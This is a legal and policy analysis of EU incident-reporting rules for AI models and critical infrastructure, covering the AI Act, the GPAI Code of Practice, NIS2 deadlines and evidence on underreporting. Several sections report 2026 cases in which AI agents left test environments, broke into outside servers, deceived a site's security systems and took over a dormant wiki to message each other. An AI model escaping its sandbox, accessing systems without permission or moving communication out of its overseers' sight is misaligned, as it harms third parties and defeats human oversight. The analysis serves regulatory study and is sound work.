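The new category fills an obvious gap, but its legal basis is uncertain. The Code is voluntary and cannot amend the Act. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models also include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that those guidelines are not binding either. A developer that signed the Code has promised to report a serious breach even if nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. A developer that did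 not sign can argue that Article 3(49) contains a complete list of harms and that a breach isn't on it.

The Code also covers near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the term is absent from the AI Act but appears in three of the Code's measures. A signatory must use information about near misses when it identifies the risks of its models. If near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable, it must reassess its whole safety framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report, the document describing a model, its risks and its safeguards.

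A company would almost certainly need to keep a record of near misses to do any of this, but the Code does not require it to report each one to the AI Office. Developers therefore track a broad class of events and report a narrow one. This is a reasonable compromise if companies classify events correctly, but an authority cannot check whether an unreported event was really a near miss.

### The 2026 cases

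In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the company's test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI reported it to the AI Office.

In another case, from the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The case became public later, after outside researchers found it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents acted in ways their developer had not intended. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm.

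Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's in July. During tests, one of its models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the intrusions.

All of these events easily meet the early parts of the definition, but it is harder to identify a harm. The agents were AI systems, and their behaviour was unexpected. Hugging Face would not have suffered that intrusion without OpenAI's models, and the wiki would have stayed dormant.

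Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face case, because the intrusion killed or injured no one, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Most of this is hard to dispute, but the points about fundamental rights and property depend on details. The Charter protects personal data, so if the models had copied the private records of many thousands of users, a regulator could argue that the incident led to a large-scale infringement of data protection law. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported intrusions by AI agents exposed no personal data.

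The argument that an intrusion seriously harms property is weaker. The victim must investigate and may have to rebuild some of its systems, which can be expensive. But under the Commission's draft, cost alone does not make damage serious, and a server that still works has not lost its intended use. To count an intrusion as property damage, a regulator would have to treat network security as a form of property, which would go well beyond the draft's examples.

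The same analysis applies to the Anthropic case, but three organisations were affected and each may have held different data, so one intrusion could count as a serious incident even if the others do not. Both cases are fairly simple under the Code. In each, a model entered computer systems without permission, which is a cybersecurity breach, and a signatory would have to report it unless it could show that the breach wasn't serious.

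The wiki is the hardest case to fit into either text. Applying Article 3(49), Hennis finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure, no apparent breach of fundamental rights and nothing close to serious damage to property. The wiki incident is also not clearly a cybersecurity breach, because filling an abandoned website with messages, though a nuisance to its owner, may not have required breaking any security measure. TNW notes more broadly that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without triggering any obvious reporting deadline if there is no concrete consequence.

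| Element | Hugging Face | German wiki | Anthropic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known | None known |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known | None known | None known |
| Infringement of fundamental rights | Possible if personal data was exposed on a large scale | None apparent | Possible if personal data was exposed on a large scale |
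| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | Very unlikely | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Very likely | Doubtful | Very likely |

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed an incident report about it. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face case but not the wiki. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks by the Commission in early September, so one outlet probably misunderstood which incident the report concerned. Euractiv's version may be more reliable because it explicitly distinguishes the two cases.

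Euractiv also covers an incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

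Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since the one case it clearly reported also seems to be the most serious. That inference is plausible, and a narrow reading would be legally defensible. If Hennis is right about the wiki and OpenAI's account of RubyGems is accurate, neither event falls under Article 3(49).

### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

According to TNW, OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion as an internal research model that it had never released. If Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, a company may have no duty to report incidents caused by an unreleased model, even fatal ones.

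Several provisions support this narrow reading. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act, and according to recital 97, providers' obligations apply once a model is on the market.

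Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, concludes from these definitions that the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, all apply only once a model is placed on the market. In Zhang's view, the legislators regulated AI models as finished products, but the failures of 2026 happened before there was a product. Constantin reports that lawyers have cited the research exemption to object to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

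The wider reading starts from recital 115, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 115*, which describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" would be odd if the duty began only after release. But recitals explain a law's articles and cannot create duties on their own. The word also makes sense under the narrow reading, because companies keep developing models that are already on sale.

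*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes a more promising argument from a different part of recital 97. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". So if OpenAI gave its staff in Dublin a coding agent based on an unreleased model, the Act could cover that model even if no customer ever used it.

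Companies use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training. The Commission's guidelines list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market.

Two exemptions limit this argument. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this second exemption narrowly, as covering an experiment to understand how neural networks work but not research aimed at improving a product. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes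 only that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use.

Even Pistillo's reading might not cover the Hugging Face case, because Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) arguably excludes research and testing before any internal use from the Act. OpenAI's research model was probably covered if staff in the EU already used it for their work, but probably not if it existed only in tests. The same behaviour could therefore be reportable or exempt depending on when the company gave its employees access.

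Duties that begin before release do not fully solve this problem. Article 55 and the Code require providers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Pistillo treats these duties as a separate matter because they concern models that the Act covers anyway. But a company can decide after an incident whether to release the model. If the duty to report depended on that decision, a developer that cancelled the release could perhaps argue that it never had anything to report.

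For a model that is still only being tested, the Act's text better supports the narrow reading, but its purpose supports the wider one, since developers know least about a model's behaviour when they have just begun to test it. The Commission evidently believes it can at least ask about such testing, but no court has ruled on this.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case make this plausible. The models broke into another company's servers, which fits the Code's cybersecurity category, and OpenAI had signed the Code. Two models were involved, so if the less active one was already on the market, its part in the intrusion could have triggered Article 55 even if the other was not.

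Without those facts, the duty is much weaker. Suppose a developer that has not signed the Code tests a single unreleased model, and the model enters a hospital's network, looks around and leaves. The developer could argue that Article 55 does not cover the model, that no harm on the list occurred, and that it has made no promise to report breaches. It might well win on all three points, even though the event would be at least as alarming as the one at Hugging Face.

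### Should potential harm count?

Under NIS2, the hospital in this example would very likely have to report the intrusion, because its network has been compromised and an intruder with that access is capable of causing severe disruption. This duty applies whether the intruder was a person or a program. Under the AI Act, the company whose model broke in may not have to report it, even though the company has the best information about why the model behaved that way.

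The obvious fix would be to add potential harm to Article 3(49). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting laws include near misses. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the dispute about unreleased models. The brief warns that future incidents could reveal important safety failures without anyone being required to report them.

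The case for earlier warning is strong for AI because luck often determines whether a failure does harm. An agent that leaves its test environment may reach a model-sharing platform or a hospital, and the flaw in its training is the same either way. The flaw may also be in other copies of the model, or in competitors' models trained with similar methods. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both entered outside organisations in the summer of 2026, and Fischer and Presta add that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. An authority that requires a report only after an injury will miss most of the evidence that could have prevented the injury.

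*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk fields formally collect near misses to help detect problems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The paper also shows that the definition of an AI incident is still far from settled. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only actual harm as an incident and, as the Commission's draft explains, uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for potentially harmful events.

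One objection to judging incidents by the harm they could have caused is that the standard is vague. When a criminal breaks into an electricity distributor, the company can at least list the systems the criminal reached and work out what a person could do from there. It is harder to decide what harm an AI agent could have caused. If the test is what the agent's skills would have allowed, almost any lapse by a very capable model could in theory have led to a death. The test could instead be what the agent was likely to do, but nobody has a reliable way to determine that yet.

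NIS2's wording would probably not cover the wiki case, because a takeover of an abandoned website can hardly cause severe disruption or considerable damage. The case is still worrying because agents found a way to communicate that their developer had not planned, and might use it for something worse elsewhere. Under a test that covered this, companies would have to judge what a pattern of behaviour could lead to in other settings, and their judgments would differ widely.

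The other objection is the volume of reports. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts the number of incidents of misaligned behaviour in the tens of thousands. Even 20,000 reports a year would come to about 385 a week, whereas Germany received about eight a week under its potential-harm rule for critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar strain inside AI companies, where automated monitors already raise more alerts than staff can easily check. The AI Office would probably need automatic triage, and could still overlook the few reports that matter.

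The total depends heavily on whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The wiki could count as one incident or 18,000. The 2024 regulation under NIS2 offers a partial model because it groups certain recurring incidents that have the same apparent root cause. If AI law did the same for near misses, a flaw that produced hundreds of similar lapses would lead to one report.

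A broad duty could also discourage testing. Developers run safety tests to provoke dangerous behaviour. If they had to report every test that did so, the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports and might look the most dangerous. Bart Groothuis raised a similar worry about security staff during the negotiations on NIS2. If a test finds a problem while the model stays inside its test environment, the test has worked as intended, and there is little reason to treat it as an incident.

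These objections are convincing against a rule that simply adds "capable of causing" to Article 3(49), but much less so against one that first requires a concrete event. NIS2 does this by covering only events that have compromised data or services. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a model entering a computer system without the owner's permission. The company would need to consider what harm the access could have caused only after such an event.

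Under such a rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would very likely have had to report their models' intrusions, regardless of whether the models were on the market or the companies had signed the Code. A failed escape attempt would stay in the company's own records, where the Code already expects signatories to track near misses.

The wiki would probably still fall outside the reporting duty. Legislators could cover it by adding a separate trigger for agents that operate for a sustained period outside the environment their developer assigned to them. But a list of triggers based on the failures of 2026 will miss new kinds of failure, so someone would have to keep updating it. The Commission can revise its guidance and reporting template much faster than the EU can amend the Act, but neither the guidance nor the template would bind a company that insisted on the wording of Article 3(49).

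## Deadlines and staged reports

Under NIS1, an operator had to report a significant incident "without undue delay". The directive set no limit in hours or days, so an operator that reported after a week could argue that it needed that time to find out what had happened.

NIS2 splits the report into stages instead of setting a single fixed deadline, because no single report can be both an early warning and a full explanation. Recital 101 describes this as a balance between swift and in-depth reporting.

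### The stages under NIS2

Article 23(4) sets out the stages:

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Any updates to the warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and indicators of compromise if available |
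| Intermediate report | At the authority's request | Relevant status updates |
| Final report | One month after submitting the notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause or type of threat, the measures taken, and any effects in other countries |

Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as the address of a server the attackers used, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. They are probably the most useful part of the notification to the next potential victim.

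The first two deadlines run from the same moment, but the month for the final report starts when the organisation submits its notification. A hospital that files the notification after 10 hours therefore has to finish its investigation sooner than one that waits until hour 72, which slightly penalises prompt notification. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month after it has dealt with the incident.

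Article 23(5) also requires the CSIRT or competent authority to respond with initial feedback without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. If the organisation asks, the authority must also advise it on limiting the damage, and the CSIRT must provide additional technical support. If the incident looks like a crime, the authority must explain how to report it to the police. "Where possible" makes the time limit rather weak, but the prospect of help still gives an organisation some reason to report before it understands what has happened.

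### When a company "becomes aware"

Article 23 does not define "becoming aware", although the first two deadlines depend on it. The recitals to the Commission's 2024 regulation define it for the digital businesses that regulation covers. Such a business is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred.

Suppose an alarm goes off at a cloud company at 3:00, and at 11:00 an analyst concludes that someone has broken in and could shut down the service. The 24 hours start at 11:00. If nobody looks at the alarm until Thursday, the 24 hours probably start then. The company should assess the alarm promptly, but the recitals set no time limit, so the vagueness of "without undue delay" remains in the period before the 24 hours start.

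The potential-harm test should shorten that period, but the clock still cannot start for an intruder whom nobody has noticed.

### Do the stages work?

There is hardly any public evidence on how often early warnings arrive late or how much work they divert from incident response, partly because the rules are new and NIS2 doesn't require anyone to publish these figures. By November 2024, 23 member states had missed the deadline for putting NIS2 into national law, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. National contact points send ENISA anonymised totals every three months, but Article 23(9) does not require them to state how many reports were late.

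An early warning can be adequate even if it contains very little. Recital 102 limits it to the information needed to make the authority aware of the incident and to let the organisation seek help. A hospital that reports that it suspects a criminal attack and knows of no effects abroad has probably done enough for the first day.

Under the same recital, governments should ensure that the first two reports do not divert staff from handling the incident, but it doesn't explain how. The warning should take only a few minutes to write. Deciding whether the incident is significant is harder, and the people best able to judge that are usually the ones trying to stop it. At a workshop before the rules applied, companies told ECSO that early estimates of financial loss are difficult and that an incident's significance can change as the assessment continues. Their prediction is plausible, but they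 have a stake in the rules, and nobody has yet published figures to test it.

### The AI deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act returns to NIS1's wording, "without undue delay". Article 73, on high-risk systems, sets specific deadlines. According to Kennedys, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is affected. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

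Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, gives signatories the same limits and adds one for cybersecurity breaches:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
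| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run it. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The signatory doesn't need proof that the model was the cause, only a suspicion that this is reasonably likely. The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define the term.

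As under NIS2, someone has to decide when the company became aware. The Code does not specify whether an automated alert that no employee has read counts as awareness, which matters when monitors raise more alerts than staff can easily check. But it requires signatories to look for incidents in media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report problems. A signatory that ignored all of these would struggle to justify learning of an incident late.

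Setting deadlines by type of harm also means that a company may not know which deadline applies until it has passed. Suppose a model damages equipment at a power station, and engineers need four days to establish that the damage can't be repaired. The two-day deadline applied from the start, but the developer only learns this on day four. The Code allows for doubt about whether the model caused the disruption, but not expressly for doubt about whether the disruption is irreversible, so a careful developer would have to assume that it is. NIS2 avoids this problem by applying the same 24-hour deadline to every significant incident.

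After the initial report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This definition sensibly doesn't force a developer to announce a cause it has not found. But it also sets no fixed date by which the AI Office must receive an explanation, since a developer without a remedy can keep sending updates indefinitely.

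### What the Commission's template requires

The Commission's November 2025 template for general-purpose models follows nine items in the Code, which act legal list. To see what each involves, suppose a developer that has signed the Code is testing an agent built on a model it already sells. The agent leaves its test environment and uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's patient-record system. The developer would have to provide:

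1. **Dates.** When the incident started and ended, or the best estimates available.
2. **Harm and victims.** Here, the breach at the hospital and any patients whose records the agent opened.
3. **Chain of events.** How the agent left the test environment, found the password and reached the records.
4. **Model.** Which model was involved.
5. **Evidence.** A description of the material that shows the model's involvement, such as activity logs. The developer does not have to attach the logs themselves.
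6. **Response.** What the developer has done or intends to do, such as withdrawing the agent's internet access.
7. **Recommendations.** What the authorities should do, if anything. The developer might suggest warning other hospitals that use the same software.
8. **Root cause.** The model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around.
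9. **Patterns.** Related findings from monitoring the model after its release, including data on near misses.

The initial report covers the first seven items, and the final report covers all nine. The developer must answer to the best of its knowledge and record what it doesn't yet know, so it can't justify a late initial report by saying it is still looking for the root cause.

Regulators probably read the part of a report that describes the company's response most closely. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told companies that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to TNW.

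The template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal points out that one would expect it. More importantly, none of the nine items is the date the company became aware of its model's involvement. The incident's start date is no substitute, because an agent may be active for weeks before anyone notices. The AI Office would have to ask the company separately before it could tell whether a report was on time.

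The Commission's own draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems does better. It includes the type of report and the dates of detection and awareness. It also lets a provider close a case as non-reportable and explain why, so the provider can report early and correct itself later.

### One incident on both timelines

In the hospital example, the hospital reports under NIS2 and the developer reports under the Code. Suppose both become aware of the incident at 9:00 on 1 March and submit every report at its deadline. The developer resolves the incident on 20 April by retraining the model and rebuilding its test environment.

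| Date | Hospital to the CSIRT | Developer to the AI Office | What the authorities know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 2 March, 9:00 | Early warning | Nothing yet | The CSIRT knows of a suspected malicious break-in |
| 3 March, 9:00 | CSIRT responds, where possible | Nothing yet | The CSIRT may have learned more while helping |
| 4 March, 9:00 | Notification | Nothing yet | The CSIRT has a first estimate of the damage and perhaps technical traces |
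| 6 March | | Initial report, items 1 to 7 | The AI Office learns which model was involved and roughly what it did |
| 3 April | | First four-week update | The AI Office learns whatever the developer has found out about the cause |
| 4 April | Final report | | The CSIRT knows how the intruder got in and what the hospital has repaired |
| 20 April | | Incident resolved | The 60 days for the final report begin |
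| 19 June | | Final report, items 1 to 9 | The AI Office has the full root cause analysis |

The CSIRT hears about the break-in four days before the AI Office does, but it may think a human criminal is responsible. The hospital can see a stolen password and some unusual traffic, but it can't tell that an AI model was involved, let alone why the model behaved that way, unless the developer tells it. Commitment 9 requires the developer to report to authorities but not to the victim.

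The full explanation can take up to 110 days to reach the AI Office, though the developer should include a root cause in an earlier update if it has one. If the developer did not notice its model's involvement until 22 March, its initial report would be due on 27 March. By then the hospital could have spent more than three weeks looking for the wrong kind of intruder.

A developer that had not signed the Code would have no fixed deadlines, so the AI Office would have to argue afterwards about whether any delay was undue.

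### The wiki report

That argument is hard to have in public, as the takeover of the German wiki shows. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the agents' activity to May. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. On 7 September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report", according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

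Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. OpenAI was fairly prompt if it arrived in June, but if it arrived on the weekend after the researchers published, OpenAI reported only after the story was public. Everything the Commission has confirmed is consistent with either date, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was undue.

OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI had become aware on 15 August, to pick a hypothetical date, a report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due by 20 August and one on serious harm to property by 30 August. But Constantin finds that the wiki incident does not fit either category cleanly, so the only deadline would be "without undue delay",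 if the duty to report applied at all.

The case for the five-day deadline may be stronger than it first appears. According to The Brussels Times, the agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, and got around this restriction by deceiving its security systems. If so, the incident looks more like a breach than spam, although it is doubtful whether the breach was serious.

News reports also conflict on whether the incident report concerned the wiki. The Commission could have settled both questions by publishing only the report's date and subject.

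OpenAI has since announced an internal framework to speed up its incident reporting, which Euractiv dates to mid-September. The framework may well help, but the company can change it whenever it likes. Fischer and Presta observe that, for now, companies decide when to report.

### How short should AI deadlines be?

The best argument for long deadlines is that explaining a model's behaviour takes time. To find out why an agent left its test environment, a developer may have to repeat the test many times, compare versions of the model and search its training data. A root cause reported on the first day would mostly be a guess and could mislead the AI Office.

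But this argument applies only to the explanation. The developer can often establish within hours which systems the agent entered, whether it still has access and whether anyone has stopped it. The hospital's technicians need those facts at once, as does any other organisation the agent may have entered, and five days is too long to wait when the break-in may still be going on. The Code already separates the facts from the root cause, so there is no obvious reason to delay both.

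But a 24-hour warning is useful only if someone acts on it. A CSIRT has technicians who can help the victim, and NIS2 requires a response. The AI Office is a regulator, and as TNW note, a report does not oblige it to take any enforcement step. If the EU copied the 24-hour deadline without requiring a response, developers would have to write more reports and victims would be no safer. The warning should therefore also go to the CSIRT in the victim's country.

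For other harms, speed matters less. If a recruitment tool rejects qualified women, one more day of delay does limited damage, and the developer may need a week or two of data to confirm the pattern, so fifteen days is reasonable. The Code is right to vary its deadlines, but their length should depend on how quickly a warning could prevent further harm.

For intrusions, I would add a warning within 24 hours that states only which systems are affected, whether the agent still has access, and who can answer questions. The developer could keep the existing five days for the first seven items and should give a provisional root cause in its first four-week update, even if it can only say that it doesn't know yet. A company should be able to withdraw a false alarm as easily as under the draft template for high-risk systems. The form also needs a field for the date the company became aware of the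 incident, because the AI Office cannot enforce any of these deadlines without it.

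## Why incidents go unreported

An authority can find out whether incidents are missing from its records only by comparing those records with another source, such as news stories, calls to a technical helpline or a survey. Rough comparisons of this kind in British and EU reviews since 2020 suggest that mandatory reports covered only a small share of the incidents at essential services, but they provide much less evidence about why.

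Suppose a regulator supervises three water companies and receives no reports all year. At company A, ransomware locked the billing system, but the water kept flowing, so the incident fell below the reporting threshold. At company B, attackers have been inside the network since March and nobody has noticed. Company C found an intruder in the controls of its pumping stations and concluded that it had to report the incident, but chose not to. The regulator cannot tell from its records that any of these incidents happened.

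| Cause of the missing report | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Company A | A lower or wider threshold |
| Never detected | Company B | Better monitoring, and tips from outsiders |
| Detected and withheld | Company C | A lower cost of reporting, or a higher risk of exposure |

Only company C broke its duty to report. The threat of a larger fine might have persuaded it to comply, but would do nothing about the attackers at company B. Company A can obey the law without telling the regulator anything.

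### Estimating how many are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of what is missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Here is the same method with invented numbers. A regulator receives 40 incident reports in a year. Independent monitors, who search news stories and security blogs without seeing the regulator's files, find 30 incidents. Ten incidents appear on both lists. The monitors therefore found 10 of the 40 reported incidents, or a quarter. If they are just as good at finding unreported incidents, their 30 are also about a quarter of the total:

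estimated total = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together, the two lists contain 60 different incidents. By this estimate, another 60 are on neither list, and companies reported one incident in three.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. That is often false. When an attack makes the news, monitors find it easily, and the company has little to gain from hiding it. The overlap between the lists is then too large and the estimated total too small. A second set of invented numbers shows by how much:

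| | Publicised incidents | Quiet incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Reported to the regulator | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by monitors | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| On both lists | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regulator would still see 40, 30 and 10 and calculate a total of 120, when the real total is 260. Companies reported a third of the publicised incidents but only a tenth of the unpublicised ones, so they reported about 15% overall. If they had also reported a third of the unpublicised incidents, the 20 reports of those incidents would have come from only 60 incidents, and the estimate of 120 would have been right.

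The estimate can also be too high if monitors concentrate on companies they suspect of hiding incidents, because the overlap shrinks. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With five shared incidents it would be 240, and with 15 it would be 80. Both lists must use the same threshold, or the monitors' list will include incidents that nobody had to report. An incident that nobody has noticed can't appear on either list, so the method can't help with company B.

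The official evidence on NIS1 comes from simpler comparisons and from asking people.

### The European Commission's evaluation

National authorities told the European Commission during its country visits that hardly any incident had reached a NIS1 threshold, so they received very few reports. The Commission made 27 visits, 12 of them by video, and also analysed 231 questionnaires from the authorities and companies it met. It concluded that high thresholds prevented authorities from forming a full view of the threats.

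The conclusion is plausible, given how high some of the thresholds were. But it depends heavily on the authorities' own explanation, and authorities can't directly see incidents that companies keep from them. When an authority receives no reports, it can't tell how many of the unreported incidents fell below the threshold and how many were like those at companies B and C.

The Commission acknowledged that its evidence was weak. It lacked historical data, relied mainly on consultations, and received survey answers from authorities in only 22 of the 27 member states. It also did not measure how many incidents the companies had suffered, so its figures do not show what share of incidents were reported.

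The incident count in the impact assessment does not fill that gap. The European Commission cites almost 450 cybersecurity incidents in 2019 that involved European critical infrastructure, such as health, finance and energy. Authorities described "very few" reports, but the first EU-wide summary, from the same year, listed 432, which is close to the Commission's count of incidents. The two figures may cover different incidents and different periods, so comparing them does not show whether reporting was good or bad. The 432 reports average about 15 for each of the 28 countries then in the EU, which is very low for seven sectors.

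### What the UK found

The UK kept its version of NIS1, the NIS Regulations 2018, after it left the EU. In its first review, the UK government (2020) said it was too early to judge the regulations' long-term impact. Its *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022) is more useful here because it includes counts.

The regulations covered 605 organisations under 12 regulators. Those regulators recorded 13 incidents in 2019, or about one for every 47 organisations, and 12 in 2020. Some of these incidents may not have been cyberattacks.

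Meanwhile, organisations in the same sectors were informally telling the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical agency, about far more incidents, which the review calls a "stark contrast". Companies may have been willing to talk to the NCSC because it helps victims and does not enforce the regulations, and may have avoided the regulators for fear of being fined.

That probably explains part of the difference, but the law explains much of it too. British companies had to report an incident only if it disrupted their service, so a power company with ransomware on its office computers had good reason to call the NCSC but no duty to tell its regulator. Some callers may also have been organisations outside the regulations, because the comparison is between whole sectors and the regulated companies within them.

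Other British evidence suggests the threshold was a large part of the problem. *NIS guidance updates*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, describes several incidents between 2020 and 2022 that Ofcom believed could have had a significant impact on essential services. All of them fell below its reporting thresholds, which had not changed in substance since 2018. For cloud companies and other digital services, the UK had inherited thresholds that counted users across the EU. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the government's view that these were "generally too high to trigger reporting in the United Kingdom".

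The count rose to 22 in 2021, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), an impact assessment by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) for a planned overhaul of the regulations. The ministry blames underreporting on the narrow definition of a reportable incident. It adds that the press covered several prominent incidents about which regulators never received crucial details, and cites a 2021 Sky News story about nine cyberattacks on the transport sector that the reporting rules did not capture.

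The same document says the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. Dividing 22 by 204 would not give a reporting rate, because the figures cover different years and the NCSC also helps retailers and other companies outside the regulations. Still, a system that produced no more than 22 reports in any of the three years was probably missing many incidents.

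### Surveys of companies

A survey can reveal incidents that no authority knows about, if someone at the company noticed them and is willing to admit it. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of 2,112 businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Only 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive breach externally, according to a summary of the results by the law firm Alston & Bird.

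The 40% figure is a poor guide to how often a power company would obey a legal duty to report a serious break-in, because the survey covers businesses of every kind, and most of them have no duty under the NIS Regulations. The survey also counts failed attacks, and a bakery that deletes a fake invoice has nothing to report to a regulator. Phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails or set up fake websites, affected 88% of the businesses that identified any breach or attack, and the median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack was £0.

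The survey is better evidence on detection. Among large businesses, 69% identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of businesses in the smallest size group. The UK government suggests that smaller organisations may notice less because their monitoring is less sophisticated, though criminals may also prefer large targets. NIS2 covers many medium-sized organisations that NIS1 left out. If they detect a smaller share of attacks than large organisations do, a low reporting rate among them will partly reflect undetected attacks.

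### What companies have to lose

A company that has found a reportable incident can compare the cost of reporting it with the risk of staying silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report would cost €2 million in legal fees, staff time and lost contracts, and that exposure after a cover-up would cost €20 million. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Many companies report because the law requires it, but the calculation suggests that a remedy has to make reporting cheaper, exposure more expensive or exposure more likely.

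Reporting an incident can also damage a company's reputation. In the British survey, 3% of businesses said that a breach or attack had damaged their reputation, up from 1% a year earlier. The low figure could mean that companies worry too much about this, or that their reputations survived because so few of them told anyone about the incident.

Fear of punishment is another reason. The UK government found signs that companies were reluctant to report because they might face financial penalties, even though reporting an incident is not in itself grounds for one. British regulators had not yet issued any penalties under the regulations, so the fear did not come from experience. It may still have been reasonable, because a company that knows it has neglected its security can expect difficult questions after a report, and it could be fined even if no other company has been.

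Some of this evidence is weak. Only 82 organisations answered the British survey, or 14% of those covered, and the invitations came through their own regulators. Only the review team could see individual answers, but a company that had hidden an incident was still unlikely to take part. The reasons given in such surveys therefore come mostly from the companies with the least to hide.

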